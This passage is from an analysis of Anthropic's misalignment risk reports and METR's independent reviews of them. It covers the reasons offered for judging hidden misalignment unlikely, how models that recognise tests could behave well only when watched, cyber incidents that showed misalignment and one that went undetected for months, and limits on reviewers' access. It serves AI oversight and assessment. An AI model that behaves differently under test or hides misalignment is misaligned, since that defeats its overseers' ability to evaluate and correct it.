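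- **Completeness:** Anthropic has considered enough of the possible threats, and the risk that somebody deliberately makes a model misaligned is low.

This layout is a strength because its wording shows an assessor which claims to examine most closely. If a model did have hidden, pervasive misalignment, Anthropic would have only moderate confidence in its safeguards, so the conclusion depends heavily on such misalignment being very unlikely.

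Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking so: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes that researchers designed to be adversarial, the training it gave these models, and its alignment assessment. It uses no stronger word than "unlikely" for what each reason supports on its own, and for two of them it says only "somewhat unlikely". The overall judgment of "very unlikely" therefore depends on combining the reasons, which works well only if they are fairly independent.

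Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four reasons cuts the odds of hidden misalignment fourfold. If they are all independent, together they cut the odds 256-fold. But the alignment assessment and the experience with earlier models may both rely on tests that a model can recognise. If a model behaves well because it recognises them, neither reason is evidence against hidden misalignment, and the other two cut the odds only 16-fold. An assessor should therefore ask which reasons could fail together.

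### Which claims assume continuity

The argument from earlier models assumes continuity most openly. Anthropic reasoned in an appendix to the pilot that models with similar designs, trained in similar ways at similar scales, will probably have similar faults, and researchers had already spent several person-years looking for dangerous goals in Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic had also seen no major change in its older models' behaviour between internal testing and public use, which suggested that its tests were a fair guide.

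Other claims also depend on continuity. The claim about covert capabilities depends on the models' abilities not having jumped since the tests. The alignment assessment is useful only if models behave in real use much as they do when tested. The claims about safeguards depend on people continuing to use and supervise the models in roughly the same way, which is difficult in a company that gives the models more of its work every month.

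The August report has some evidence of gradual progress. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic judged that Model 2, the most capable model in the report, was noticeably better than Claude Mythos 5 at many internal tasks, but a smaller leap than Mythos Preview had been in April. This supports applying experience with Mythos 5 to Model 2, though a larger leap had happened only a few months earlier.

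Anthropic lists among the limitations of its argument that "relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale". The sudden jump on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range has since shown that the worry about capabilities is reasonable. A sudden change in propensities, meaning what a model tends to do, would be harder to notice, because a model that recognised tests could behave well in all of them. Anthropic is honest to admit the limitation, but it would be more useful to an assessor if it included a number, like the pilot's fivefold limit. A big enough step in training would then suspend the argument from earlier models.

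The evidence that models behave in use as they do in tests weakened during 2026. One of the pilot's arguments for this continuity was that problems Anthropic saw in use had generally shown up in testing first. But Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no warning of misalignment as severe as that seen in the cyber incidents, which led the company to raise its risk rating from "very low" to "low" in August.

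Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found three of the incidents by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. The search missed some transcripts that belonged in that group. Anthropic noticed them in August, while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Opus 4.6, that had gone undetected since January.

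Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible" in February, but an incident of the kind that later raised the rating had already happened without anyone knowing. Experience with earlier models is strong evidence only if their faults have been searched for thoroughly. Anthropic responded well by widening its search to about 481 million transcripts, and found no other case of similar or worse severity. That is much better evidence than the absence of complaints, though the company used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that initially looked suspicious.

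Anthropic also included Claude's own review of the misalignment assessment. Claude may well find gaps in the reasoning, but an assessor should not count its review as independent, because the assessment concerns whether Claude itself is trustworthy.

### What METR could see and publish

Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of these reports but came to welcome them, because Anthropic had revealed alarming information it did not have to publish. His view depends on the company not having quietly left out the worst. Most readers cannot check that, so they rely on reviewers, whose access has varied widely.

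| METR's review | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot report, October 2025 | The unredacted report, internal material, written answers and an interview with one employee | Reviewed the text for confidential information and changed nothing |
| February report on automated research, spring 2026 | The report, a private supplement and material from an earlier review | Could redact or veto, and did neither |
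| August report on misalignment, October 2026 | The internal version of the report | Could redact or veto, and did neither |
| August report on automated research, November 2026 | The private version and extensive other data | Could redact non-public information |

METR had also seen unredacted material for a separate sabotage report on Opus 4.6, which METR (2026) reviewed in March. Anthropic had removed five passages from the public version of that report.

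METR thought the redactions in the pilot struck a reasonable balance. They covered technical matters such as how Anthropic filters data and trains its models. But they also covered the differences between generations of models, which an outsider would need to know to judge a claim of continuity. Anthropic marked where each redaction occurred and, at METR's suggestion, added a description of the kind of evidence it had removed.

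Jurkovic and colleagues describe their October review of the misalignment section as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. When Anthropic reviewed their text, they changed some wording and improved part of their method in response, but did not change any conclusions. Reviewers who see only the report can judge whether its claims support each other, but they are unlikely to discover that one of its facts is wrong, as METR did with the pilot when it questioned Anthropic about training. The misalignment argument depends on facts about training and past incidents, so it needed the deeper review more than most, and an assessor should not treat the October review as a check on those facts.

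A company's veto over publication matters even when it goes unused, because readers see only the reviews the company has allowed and may never learn that a critical one existed. Anthropic reduced this risk in the spring by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the February report. People would then have asked why if the review had not appeared. Anthropic also let METR publish its finding that the evidence was inadequate, which is a better sign of independence than many favourable reviews would be.

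METR said at the time that it wanted to limit Anthropic's control to redactions. It got closer to this in November, when it could disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything from its review and whether any of its findings depended significantly on the removed material.
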